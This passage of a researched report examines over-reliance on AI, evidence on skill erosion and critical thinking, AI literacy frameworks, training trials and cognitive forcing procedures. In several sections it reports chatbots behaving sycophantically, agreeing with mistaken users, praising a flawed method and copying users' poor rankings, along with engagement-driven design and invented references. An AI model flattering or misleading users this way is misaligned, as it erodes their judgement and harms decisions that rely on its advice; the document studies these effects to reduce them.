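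Still, the software could plausibly have helped. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees learned to examine the bowel thoroughly because of its frequent alerts. The median recorded time to withdraw the camera was nine minutes for doctors trained with AI and eight for the others, though 38% of the times were missing. The trainees also still did most of the work, including steering the camera and deciding whether a marked spot was a polyp. When the software drew a box around something they had overlooked, they could see immediately what they had missed. A novice programmer whose AI assistant writes the whole program gets much less practice.

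### Whether AI use weakens thinking in general

The experiments so far concern particular tasks, so they are far from showing that AI makes people worse at thinking in general. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft, from basic cognitive abilities. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, reports that their review argues that handing work to AI can erode particular skills, but that the underlying abilities are probably more resilient. The argument is theoretical, but it explains why someone could forget how to do long division without becoming less intelligent.

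Critical thinking includes habits that people can learn, such as asking what evidence would count against a claim, but it also depends on reasoning ability and knowledge of the subject. Four studies are often cited as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking, but none of them can establish that.

In a 2025 Microsoft survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues found that knowledge workers reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. People who feel that a task needs little thought may not check the result. But the survey did not test whether the workers thought less well. Many tools are also meant to reduce effort, and someone who lets AI format a report may put the effort she saves into the argument.

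Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) found that people who used AI more often tended to be weaker at critical thinking and to hand more mental work to tools. AI use may have weakened their thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may also turn to AI more often. The second explanation is plausible because, in Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to adopt a chatbot's wrong answers. A study that measures everyone once cannot separate the two explanations, so researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly give some of them access to AI.

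The MIT study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) measured the brain activity of a small number of people while they wrote essays, and popularized the phrase "cognitive debt". EDUCAUSE's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025) explains the phrase as the idea that reliance on AI may, over time, permanently erode critical thinking, creativity and memory. Recordings made during writing can show that people think differently when a chatbot helps, but they cannot show permanent erosion. A writer's brain should have less to do when a chatbot composes part of the essay. To find lasting harm, researchers would need to test a larger group well after they had stopped using AI, on tasks other than the essay.

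Sarah Baldeo's 2026 study of 1,923 adults should not count as evidence, although its sample is by far the largest of the four. The journal retracted it after Baldeo, who runs an AI consulting firm, refused to share her data with the editors, according to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026). Critics had noticed chart bars that did not match their labels, a reference to a nonexistent paper, and results that seemed mathematically impossible, according to Retraction Watch's earlier report, *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*. Baldeo called the chart problem a rendering error and supplied a different reference. Her company, ID Quotient Advisory Group, says in its press release *Study Suggests That AI May Act as a "Cognitive Amplifier"* (2026) that research-ethics rules and the participants' consent restrict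 the release of individual records.

Even with sound data, the study would not have answered the question. It measured people's confidence and their reliance on AI, and Baldeo herself said it did not show cognitive decline or any causal effect. Yet its title referred to "executive function attenuation", a weakening of the mental control people use to plan and concentrate, which the study did not measure.

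These weaknesses leave the question open. General critical thinking could decline slowly over years of heavy AI use, and a one-hour experiment would not detect it. For now, the evidence that people can fail to learn a particular task is much stronger than the evidence that they become worse thinkers overall.

### Uses that protect learning, and the third premise

Across several studies, people who asked AI for explanations or hints learned more than people who asked it for finished work. Most of these comparisons depend on how participants chose to use AI, but the school experiment supports the same conclusion. This is to be expected, because a learner who asks why a program fails still has to practise repairing it, and pasting in a corrected version skips that practice. A learner who asks for finished work can still learn if she then asks questions about it until she understands it, as two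 of Shen and Tamkin's participants did.

The effect of AI on learning depends on whether it replaces practice or supports it, and the finished work may look the same in both cases. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines this in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the study treats as a sign of AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the teams for two elite competitions. The study suggests that competitions without AI select people who use it to support practice rather than replace it. This interpretation is based on correlations, and elite competitors differ from other users in many ways. Still, it suggests that a test without AI can reveal gaps in skill that are hidden in a portfolio of AI-assisted work.

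The third premise of the argument for critical resilience is that using automated systems erodes necessary skills or keeps them from growing. The evidence supports this as a risk that depends on how people use the system. Randomised experiments show that ready-made help can reduce what people learn or how well they then work alone, over periods from minutes to weeks. The accountants' case shows that an organisation can also lose the ability to do a task it once did, and the research on pilots suggests that procedural reasoning fades without use. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results, and neither they nor the experiments with learners support the stronger claim that using AI inevitably damages skill.

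The premise also concerns the skills people need to notice errors, but most of these studies tested whether people could do the task alone. Shen and Tamkin's questions on diagnosing faulty code come closest to testing those skills, and they showed the largest gap. No study described here has followed trainees for years to find out whether those who learned with AI catch up, or whether they later miss more of its mistakes. Employers have to decide how to train new staff before that research is done, and a wrong choice would be hard to reverse if the experienced people who could have taught them had already retired.

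## What critical digital literacy and AI literacy mean

Employers and schools cannot wait for that research before deciding what to teach people about automated systems. Much of this teaching is called AI literacy, which can mean anything from writing better prompts to questioning whether a police force should use a risk score at all. According to the fourth premise of the argument for critical resilience, training, among other things, can reduce over-reliance, but whether a course does so will depend partly on what it teaches.

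### From critical literacy to critical AI literacy

The word "critical" in these terms goes back to Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who taught poor adults to read in the early 1960s. Brazil did not let illiterate people vote, so the lessons had political consequences. Freire wanted his pupils to question their society as they learned to read, asking why things were as they were and who gained from them. Later educators developed this into critical literacy, the ability to work out whose interests a text serves. For example, a critical reader of a newspaper report that a factory "had to" close would notice not only how many jobs were lost but also ask who decided that it had to close, and why the reporter quoted the owner but none of the workers.

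Critical digital literacy means asking the same questions about platforms and data. Somebody decided what a video feed should show first, even though the feed has no author whose argument a viewer could dispute. A critical viewer asks what the app recorded about her to choose the next video, who profits if she keeps watching, and what is missing. *What Is Critical AI Literacy?*, a post on the newsletter theslowai by a writer who works on AI in higher education, gives the example of working-class newspapers from the 1800s. Their publishers used cheap paper and bad ink, so the pages scan poorly, and AI systems trained on digitised archives end up with the same gap.

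AI literacy began as a more practical idea. In 2020 the researchers Duri Long and Brian Magerko defined it as a set of competencies that let people critically evaluate AI technologies, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool "online, at home, and in the workplace". Wikipedia's *AI literacy* article still opens with this definition. Long and Magerko included ethics among the competencies they listed, but the definition itself does not cover who owns the systems or how using them affects a person's own judgement.

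Critical AI literacy combines critical digital literacy with AI literacy. It extends AI literacy to cover when not to use a system, whose interests the system serves and how using it changes one's own judgement. A post on theslowai defines it similarly but adds AI's harm to workers and the environment. The post describes ordinary AI literacy as the technical skill of operating the machine. That description does not fit the main official frameworks, and the post's author sells a year-long course in critical AI literacy.

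### What the official frameworks expect of learners

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published two frameworks for AI competency in 2024. The student framework lists 12 competencies, grouped under a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and applications, and system design. At the highest level, students create AI tools themselves. The teacher framework lists 15 competencies, some about using AI in lessons.

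The European Commission and the OECD released *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a framework for primary and secondary schools, in June 2026. More than 2,000 people commented on the 2025 draft, according to Hillary Rowe's announcement of the same title (2026). The German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), states that the framework is not binding. It also states that AI literacy is not the same as being able to use AI tools, and that using the tools does not by itself teach it.

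The online version, the AILit Framework, lists 19 competences with a classroom exercise at each of three levels. They cover engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it (dividing work between people and AI) and shaping it. In one exercise, pupils plan a tourist's visit to their home town and compare an AI system's restaurant recommendations with other sources to find any that are outdated or invented. The draft definition, which TeachAI's *Do Our Students Have the Knowledge and Skills that Matter* reproduces, used the word "designing" for what learners do with AI, and the final version replaced it with "shaping". The new word fits pupils who propose changes to a system that someone else built.

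*DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025) is the European Commission's digital competence framework for adults and children. It has 21 competences, from searching for information to protecting personal data, and AI is one technology among many. Of the 362 statements describing what people can do at each level, 50 mention AI explicitly. Cosgrove and Cachia label another 246 as implicitly relevant to it, such as recognising that some information sources may not be trustworthy. On this view, most of what people need to deal with AI is general digital competence.

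Four abilities that bear on over-reliance are mixed together in these documents:

| Ability | AILit Framework | DigComp 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how systems work and fail | Explain how different systems produce outputs, and assess a tool's limitations | Recognise that training data affect how reliable an AI system's information is |
| Checking an output | Verify it, then justify accepting, revising or rejecting it | Assess the credibility of content and of the processes that generated it |
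| Knowing one's own tendency to defer | Reflect on how AI feedback shapes one's ideas | Recognise where one's own digital competence needs improving |
| Contesting or refusing a system | Decide whether AI suits a task, and propose changes to systems | Know and assert one's rights, and exercise choice |

Both frameworks cover checking well, but checking depends on general skills that a few lessons about AI cannot supply. OECD (2026) reports from its latest PISA study, an international test of 15-year-olds, that reading skills are declining, particularly in distinguishing fact from opinion and evaluating information critically. Looking up a claim will not help much if a pupil cannot tell whether the source supports it.

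People's own tendency to defer to automated systems gets less coverage. Hillary Rowe says the final AILit Framework emphasizes metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, more than the draft did. In one exercise, pupils compare two drafts of an essay and mark which changes they made and which came from an AI tool. But none of the framework's 19 competences requires pupils to find out how often they accept a wrong answer, which is hard to know by introspection. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants grew more confident when using a chatbot, even though it was wrong about half the time.

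In a checklist, Silk asks users whether they are at risk of deferring to the model, and whether they can show and apply their knowledge without AI. The second question is more useful because people can test their answer. Someone who defers too much may sincerely answer "no" to the first. Liu and colleagues propose that teachers plant plausible errors in some exercises and assess whether students recognise them. If 5 of 20 answers are wrong and a student accepts 4 of those 5, she learns that she missed most of the errors, which a lecture on automation bias could not have told her.

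Refusing a system and contesting it are also different abilities. The AILit Framework mainly covers a learner's own use of AI, and Hillary Rowe writes that refusing or limiting that use can be a responsible choice. A woman whom the Spanish police have scored as low risk doesn't have that choice, because the officers use the system. To contest the score, she would need to know that it exists, that an officer can overrule it and how to request that. DigComp comes closer to covering this ability with its competence on asserting rights.

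Schools may also concentrate on what examiners can measure. The 2029 PISA study will include an hour-long assessment of media and AI literacy. According to the AILit Framework's *Shaping Future Success*, students will judge the credibility, bias and purpose of digital content, but deeper thinking about training data and design decisions is outside the assessment's scope. If schools teach to this test, they will give more attention to checking a system's outputs than to asking why its designers built it as they did.

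### Hard cases

An engineer may be able to explain exactly why a language model invents references, yet paste its answers into her reports unread. Michael Rowe, in *More than prompting, more than ethics*, makes a similar point about people who write elegant prompts but accept the outputs uncritically. The engineer is probably AI-literate by Long and Magerko's definition, since she can evaluate the technology. But she falls short of DigComp's definition of competence, because it includes attitudes, which it defines as dispositions to act.

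The broader definition, which includes attitudes, is better for critical resilience. The engineer approves every output, right or wrong, so her review has the same result as accepting everything automatically. This is harmless if the system almost never makes mistakes or nobody will act on the report, but otherwise her knowledge protects no one. The drawback is that attitudes are hard to assess. An exam can show that she knows how models fail, but not whether she will read the output when she is in a hurry.

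A novice who knows nothing about models but looks up every source will catch almost every invented reference. On a task like legal research, she is a safer user than the engineer, who understands models but does not look up sources. She would still not qualify as AI literate under the AILit Framework, which treats an understanding of how AI works as the basis of AI literacy.

Her habit works only where there is a source to look up. A risk score has none, and a user asked to approve an agent's command needs to know what the command can do. A summary can also be accurate in every sentence but omit a crucial fact, which she would find only by reading the whole document. Knowing how systems fail helps people see where their usual check will not work. It also saves time, because they can start with the outputs most likely to be wrong. But the habit of checking remains useful even after developers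 fix particular faults and knowledge of those faults goes out of date.

The third case is a user who distrusts everything an AI system produces. He never follows a wrong output, but he also rejects every right one. If he works alone instead, he may do much worse than he could with the system.

In a comment on theslowai, a reader who runs a Toronto social enterprise supplying furniture to 4,000 families a year says that, in their experience, most leaders of such organisations have not started using AI, so avoidance is a bigger risk than over-reliance. The reader proposes that people also ask what they lose by not engaging with AI. The reader has long promoted AI within the organisation and offers an impression rather than data, but the question belongs in any definition that includes informed choice.

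Some people refuse AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. An illustrator might reject an image generator because its developers trained it on artists' work without permission, and a more accurate version would not change her mind. Her refusal is compatible with critical AI literacy because she has considered what the system is and whom it serves. An indiscriminate sceptic, by contrast, claims that AI is unreliable without checking whether it is.

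### Practical skill or political judgement

Educators disagree about which of these abilities should come first. Dasey, in *Skill With AI is More About Critical Doing Than Critical Thinking*, stresses "critical doing", which includes breaking a goal into parts, choosing which parts to give to AI and deciding what success would look like, all before there is any output to evaluate. His point is strong for AI agents, because giving an agent a copy of some files to reorganise, and keeping the originals elsewhere, prevents more damage than a user is likely to catch by reading the agent's permission requests. The World Economic Forum (2025) also emphasises skills for future work, including prompt engineering and algorithmic thinking, but adds empathy and ethical reasoning.

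Those who see literacy as political judgement think this leaves out the most important decisions. Theslowai cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a fraud detection system used nationality as a risk indicator and falsely accused tens of thousands of families. A careful caseworker might have cleared some of them one at a time, but checking files would not have told her whether nationality should count as a sign of fraud. Someone had chosen that rule, so somebody had to object to the rule itself.

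But political judgement does little to help people catch ordinary errors. The same post reports that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling disturbing text to make ChatGPT safe. That may be a good reason to avoid ChatGPT or to demand better pay for the workers, but knowing it will not help a lawyer spot an invented case.

The two sides therefore partly describe different abilities, and a good course could teach both. But teaching time is limited, and the AILit Framework gives priority to the practical side. Pupils learn to verify outputs from the basic level onwards, but wait until the advanced level to analyse how companies and institutions build AI systems to serve particular interests. In the exercises on shaping AI, pupils examine, evaluate, design or improve systems. They also consider whether AI should be used at all, but mainly in terms of whether it suits a given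 task.

A teacher in Freire's tradition could object that pupils get used to a system long before anyone invites them to question its existence. The practical reply is that a ten-year-old can check a restaurant's opening hours but knows too little about companies and governments to judge their motives. Teachers may also present their own political opinions as critical thinking. One safeguard is to have pupils ask the same questions about the teaching materials. The AILit Framework's expert group included an employee of the computer maker Lenovo until March 2025, and the framework takes its figures on European teenagers' use of AI from a survey by Google and Livity. Neither fact shows that the framework is wrong, but a critical reader would want to know both.

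### Do literacy programmes shift responsibility to users?

One objection to literacy programmes is that they make users responsible for problems that a system's makers ought to fix. In one AILit exercise, pupils look at screenshots of chatbots and discuss how features such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable responses might be designed to keep people engaged. A company that put such a feature into a product for children could remove it. Teaching every child to resist it is slower and will work less well for some children than for others.

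The same applies to errors. Suppose a million people use a chatbot that sometimes invents references. Giving each of them an hour's training would take a million hours, and some would still miss the invented references. If the maker had the chatbot look up each reference before displaying it, everyone would benefit, including people who never took a course. Training can also shift blame to staff, because an employer that has taught them to check can treat any error that gets through as their negligence.

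Defenders of literacy can reply that it is meant to supplement safeguards. Liu and colleagues argue that structural safeguards should set limits on how people use a system, while people adapt when conditions change. No maker can foresee every local circumstance, such as a threat that a police officer heard about an hour ago. Makers also have less reason to fix errors that nobody notices, so users who can recognise and document a fault are better placed to demand a remedy. A pupil who has learned only to check outputs may blame herself for missing an error. Critical literacy also teaches her to ask whose interests a product serves, so she may ask instead why the company released it in that state. The AILit Framework's own background material says that AI systems should be audited and regulated.

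Liu and colleagues also want AI literacy to include knowing how to stay responsible for a decision made with a tool. This is fair to a lawyer who has time to look up a citation and is free to delete it, but much less fair to a caseworker with a long queue, or to the border officers who noticed wrong records in Helios and could not get them corrected. A course does not give people the time, information or authority to do something about an error, and they can reasonably be held responsible for it only if they had all three.

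The objection is therefore strongest where an organisation offers training instead of changing the system or the working conditions. Training is tempting because it is often cheaper than redesigning a product and provides a certificate to show to a regulator. The policy think tank interface notes that the AI literacy duty in EU law, as amended, centres on organisational measures that a system's providers and deployers must choose and be able to justify. For example, caseworkers using the Home Office's IPIC tool have to justify their decision only when they reject its recommendation. One such measure might be to change that rule, since a course that urged caseworkers to question the recommendations would conflict with the procedure they use every day.

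## Whether teaching people about AI changes how they rely on it

Many users, unlike the Home Office's caseworkers, face no rule that discourages them from rejecting a system's output. Literacy programmes assume that these users will rely on AI more sensibly once they understand it. The usual reasoning, as Ibrahim and colleagues give it, is that people often over-rely on language models without knowing how the output could be flawed, so teaching them what the models can and can't do should help them decide when to follow the output.

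Teaching people about AI can reduce over-reliance only if ignorance is a main cause of it, the teaching removes that ignorance, and people act on what they learn. They also have to reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

### Is ignorance the cause?

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) compared two versions of a chatbot that novices consulted while solving complex problems. One was sycophantic, so it tended to agree with users even when they were mistaken, and the other corrected them. Unhelpful over-reliance occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic version and 3% of those with the other. Yet participants rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% did not notice the sycophancy. A lesson on sycophancy might have alerted them, but the large difference in over-reliance suggests that a chatbot that corrects users would help more.

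Other people over-rely despite a warning, like the clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays after hearing that the system was unreliable. Experience with AI may not protect people either. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities, who rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it, and how they approached their coursework.

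Students who used AI more reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand the material. For each standard deviation of extra use, reflection was 0.66 standard deviations lower, critical thinking was 0.41 lower and the need to understand was 0.21 lower. These relationships did not differ significantly between students with more and less experience of AI, or between those in earlier and later years.

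Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers also reported less engagement with their coursework. In Choudhuri and colleagues' model, these students' heavier use of AI accounts for most of the difference. This does not show that the same amount of AI use affects confident students more than hesitant ones.

The survey is weak evidence about what AI does to students. It relies on their own accounts and, like Gerlich's study of critical thinking, measured everyone only once, so it cannot separate cause from effect. Some of the published figures also look inconsistent. For example, the estimated effect of trust on reflection through use is −0.39, which lies outside its 95% confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45. Experience with AI is also different from being taught about it, since someone can use a chatbot for years without discovering how often it misleads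 her.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may be responding rationally to coursework that rewards a quick answer now and penalises shallow learning only later, if at all. This is a serious problem for literacy programmes, because a student can know exactly how chatbots fail and still have one do her work. Teaching her more about AI would not change her incentives, but a supervised test without AI might.

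### Facts and warnings

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned pupils in their last year of high school either to a control group or to read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

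Pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this share. It did make them reject more of the correct ones, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the same title. For example, if a text raised the share of correct recommendations a pupil rejects from 20% to 30% without changing how she handled wrong ones, she would get five fewer puzzles right out of 100 such puzzles than if she had never read it.

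*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compares three kinds of warning label with no label. The labels changed what people thought of the AI but not how much its advice swayed them. The researchers set a strict test for calling a label ineffective, requiring the data to rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more.

Urging people to be sceptical may even backfire. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* summarises two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which people classified images with AI advice that the researchers made worse as the task went on. Urging participants to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

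A likely reason is that a general warning doesn't help users find which answers are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest giving people plain summaries of how well a system performs, because few users know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for them. A user who knew that a chatbot was good at summarising but poor at citations would at least know to focus her checking on the citations.

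Teaching people to doubt AI output may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people used a language model to answer quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips, after researchers had planted plausible falsehoods in its output. Those who over-relied most tended to skip reading the task properly and to copy whole paragraphs, and they sometimes hesitated over a falsehood but accepted it anyway. Since they already had some doubts, they may have needed a quick way to check the output, or a reason to check it, more than a course that taught them to be suspicious.

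### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A paragraph of text or a label is very little training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

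In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They had their usual resources and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see the recommendations unaltered and half to see them with errors planted in those for three of the six cases. Three physicians then graded the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which version each participant had seen.

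| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. The averages understate the harm in the cases with errors, because they include three cases in which both groups saw the same unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, and all six cases were about equally hard, the physicians given wrong advice chose the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors, nearly 30 points below the other group.

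The trial cannot show whether the training worked because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group for comparison. If untrained physicians had lost 28 points on the reasoning score to the same errors, the training might have halved the damage, but if they had lost 14, it would have made no difference. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may be due to the unaltered advice helping.

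According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial aimed to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias, which did not require an untrained group. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again recruited only AI-trained physicians (72 in total), so it cannot isolate the effect of training either.

Even after 20 hours of training that covered critical evaluation, physicians were vulnerable to wrong advice they were free to ignore. For a hospital, a certificate from such a course is therefore not enough to show that a doctor will catch a model's errors.

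### Practice in judging answers

Teaching looks more promising when trainees practise judging a system's answers. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, with pupils mostly aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

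Two days later, 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half the suggested prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested prompt when it was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
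| Used the suggested prompt when it was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils, unlike the pupils who read Puppart and Aru's text, seem to have become more critical mainly where they had reason to be. The evidence is only suggestive, because the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between complete and incomplete prompts. The pupils may have become more willing to step in whether or not the prompt was complete. This did them no harm, since they did no worse when they replaced a complete prompt than when they kept it, whereas pupils without the workshop did worse.

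Several features of the study make its result less certain. The researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability. They then analysed the results as if each pupil had been assigned individually, which makes chance differences between classes look more meaningful than they are. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. A vague answer to a vague prompt is also easier to notice than a confident falsehood, and the workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources.

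Training can also reduce errors by changing what people ask. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people completed survival ranking tasks, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People whose own rankings were poor got worse advice, apparently because the assistant partly copied their rankings. Training in how to write prompts reduced this copying and improved the advice, though some errors remained. These preliminary results show that people can learn to get better advice, but not that they became better at recognising bad advice.

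Training can also include experience of a system's failures. In 2008, Bahner and colleagues tested this using a simulated process plant and an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some trainees met wrong diagnoses during practice, while others only heard that the aid could fail. The first group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. The experiment had only 24 participants, and checking more does not guarantee catching more errors. Still, it suggests that experiencing failures has an effect that a warning alone does not. The radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones had the opposite experience, and most of them then followed the wrong ones.

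### Inoculation against misleading advice

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes building a course around such experiences. It draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. People who encounter a weakened form of a persuasive argument and work out a reply should resist the full version better later. People who have heard only reasons for their existing view are less prepared because they haven't learned that it can be challenged.

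The theory has had some success against online misinformation. Researchers ran 90-second YouTube ads that contained weakened examples of manipulation, such as scapegoating, and reached about 5.4 million users. People who watched them were better at identifying manipulative content afterwards.

Komissarov expects learners to trust AI too much at first, then have a bad experience, such as finding that it invented a citation, and finally learn when to accept an answer, verify it or ask an expert. In one of his courses, an AI system lavishly praised a student's statistical method, but another student immediately saw a basic error in it. From then on, the first student always asked the system what was wrong with an approach before asking it for approval.

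This is a sensible habit, but an anecdote about one student doesn't show that it works, and Komissarov says that nobody has tested his approach for AI. His course with 57 students had no control group, and he was watching for the pattern he expected. He also acknowledges that the analogy with vaccines is imperfect. Inoculation normally protects a belief that people already hold, but a chatbot user needs to accept good advice as well as resist bad advice. Teaching only resistance could lead her to reject all advice.

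*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that a related form of inoculation, which targeted AI as a source, made people trust it less in general but did not reduce the influence of its false claims on their reasoning. Warning labels had much the same result. The finding does not refute Komissarov's proposal, because he wants learners to be taken in by a system themselves, not merely to distrust it. But it does mean that a drop in trust would be poor evidence that his course had worked.

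One of Komissarov's students let AI design an entire program and found it "humiliating" when the program failed during a live demonstration. A course could teach the same lesson with less embarrassment by planting an error in a private exercise.

### Finding out whether a course has worked

Course organisers often ask participants how much they have learned, but the answers may be a poor guide to how people will behave. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and general study habits had almost no correlation with their scores on the science problems. The workshop also barely changed those ratings, even though pupils who attended it behaved differently from those who did not.

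People who know more about AI may be worse judges of their own work with it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on research by Fernandes and colleagues in which the more AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their performance most. This does not show that AI courses cause overconfidence, because the researchers compared people who already differed in literacy. Frequent users, for example, may be both more knowledgeable and more confident. But the finding is a good reason not to treat people's confidence after a course as a sign of competence.

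How much people use AI is not a reliable measure either. Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to using it, so a good course might well reduce use. That would be an improvement only if people stopped using AI where it was misleading them.

Of the kinds of teaching described here, only practice has some evidence of improving behaviour, and Clerc and colleagues tested its effect only two days later. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts a month. A meta-analysis cited by Komissarov found that the effects of inoculation against misinformation weaken after about 13 days without a reminder. If AI training fades at a similar rate, staff who take a course once a year will spend most of the year without its protection.

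The simplest way to measure the effect of training would be to repeat Qazi and colleagues' trial with an untrained group added. Researchers would randomly assign physicians to receive the training or not, then give half of each group unaltered advice and the other half advice with planted errors. The benefit of training would be the difference between the trained and untrained groups in how much the errors lowered performance. Judging by the precision of the original trial, 44 trained and 44 untrained physicians would give a good chance of detecting a benefit only if training reduced the drop by about 12 points, which is most of the 14 points that the trained physicians lost. Detecting a smaller benefit would require more participants.

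A larger trial could also compare a course that only teaches facts with one that adds practice on a system that sometimes misleads. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell which part of a combined course is responsible for any effect. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), for instance, describes a pilot in which medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then did a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. Researchers should test people again after several months and report both how many wrong answers they accept from the system and how many right ones they reject. An employer that already plans to train all its staff could run such a trial at little extra cost by randomly choosing who takes the course this year and who takes it next year.

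## Procedures that make people think before they accept advice

Staff who have taken a course still have to apply it when a recommendation appears on their screen. An employer can instead design the procedure so that staff must reason for themselves before they can accept a recommendation. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites clinical research in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors did.

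With an automated system, cognitive forcing usually takes one of four forms:

- The person records her own answer. The system's output then appears, and she keeps her answer or changes it.
- The person sees the case but has to wait, perhaps for 30 seconds, before the output appears.
- The output stays hidden unless the person asks for it.
- The output appears as usual, but the person has to answer a question before accepting it, such as what evidence would change her mind.

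Some of these forms are stricter than others. Recording an answer requires at least a guess, while someone who only has to wait can spend the 30 seconds reading her email. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a recorded answer also gives auditors something to examine later.

### One benefits claim, decided twice

Suppose a caseworker has to decide a claim for housing benefit with advice from an automated system. The file contains wage records from two employers and a letter showing that one of the jobs ended in March. The system ignores the letter, adds the two wages and recommends refusing the claim because the income is too high.

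If the recommendation appears first, the caseworker reads the file to see whether it supports a refusal. She finds two wages, gets the same total as the system and refuses the claim, perhaps without reaching the letter.

If she has to record an answer first, she must work out the income herself. She finds the letter, counts one wage and records "award". When the system then recommends refusal, she knows that one of the two answers is wrong, so she checks the wages again and keeps her answer.

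Recording an answer first catches this error but can let others through:

| Caseworker's own view | System | Recommendation first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | She may accept the error | She sees the conflict and will probably keep her right answer |
| Wrong | Right | She will probably accept the right answer | She sees the conflict but may keep her wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | The error gets through | The error gets through, and the agreement may reassure her |

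People often keep their own wrong answers when an AI gives them the right one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. These are model estimates, and only five of the ten datasets include the same people judging the same cases with and without advice.

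The first situation arose in 21 of every 100 cases and the second in 13. People therefore gained about seven right answers by switching and lost between two and three. Switching every time would have been better overall, gaining 21 and losing 13. A caseworker's reluctance to switch can protect a claimant from a wrong refusal, but it also preserves the caseworker's own mistakes.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately and that a second person decide when they disagree, so nobody has to reconsider an answer. The researchers reconstructed this procedure from existing decisions in ten datasets. In every dataset it was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure did about 12 points worse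 than advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. An office that is mainly worried about the AI's errors might therefore prefer to have people record their own answer before they see the advice, even if this leads to more mistakes in total.

### The 2021 experiment

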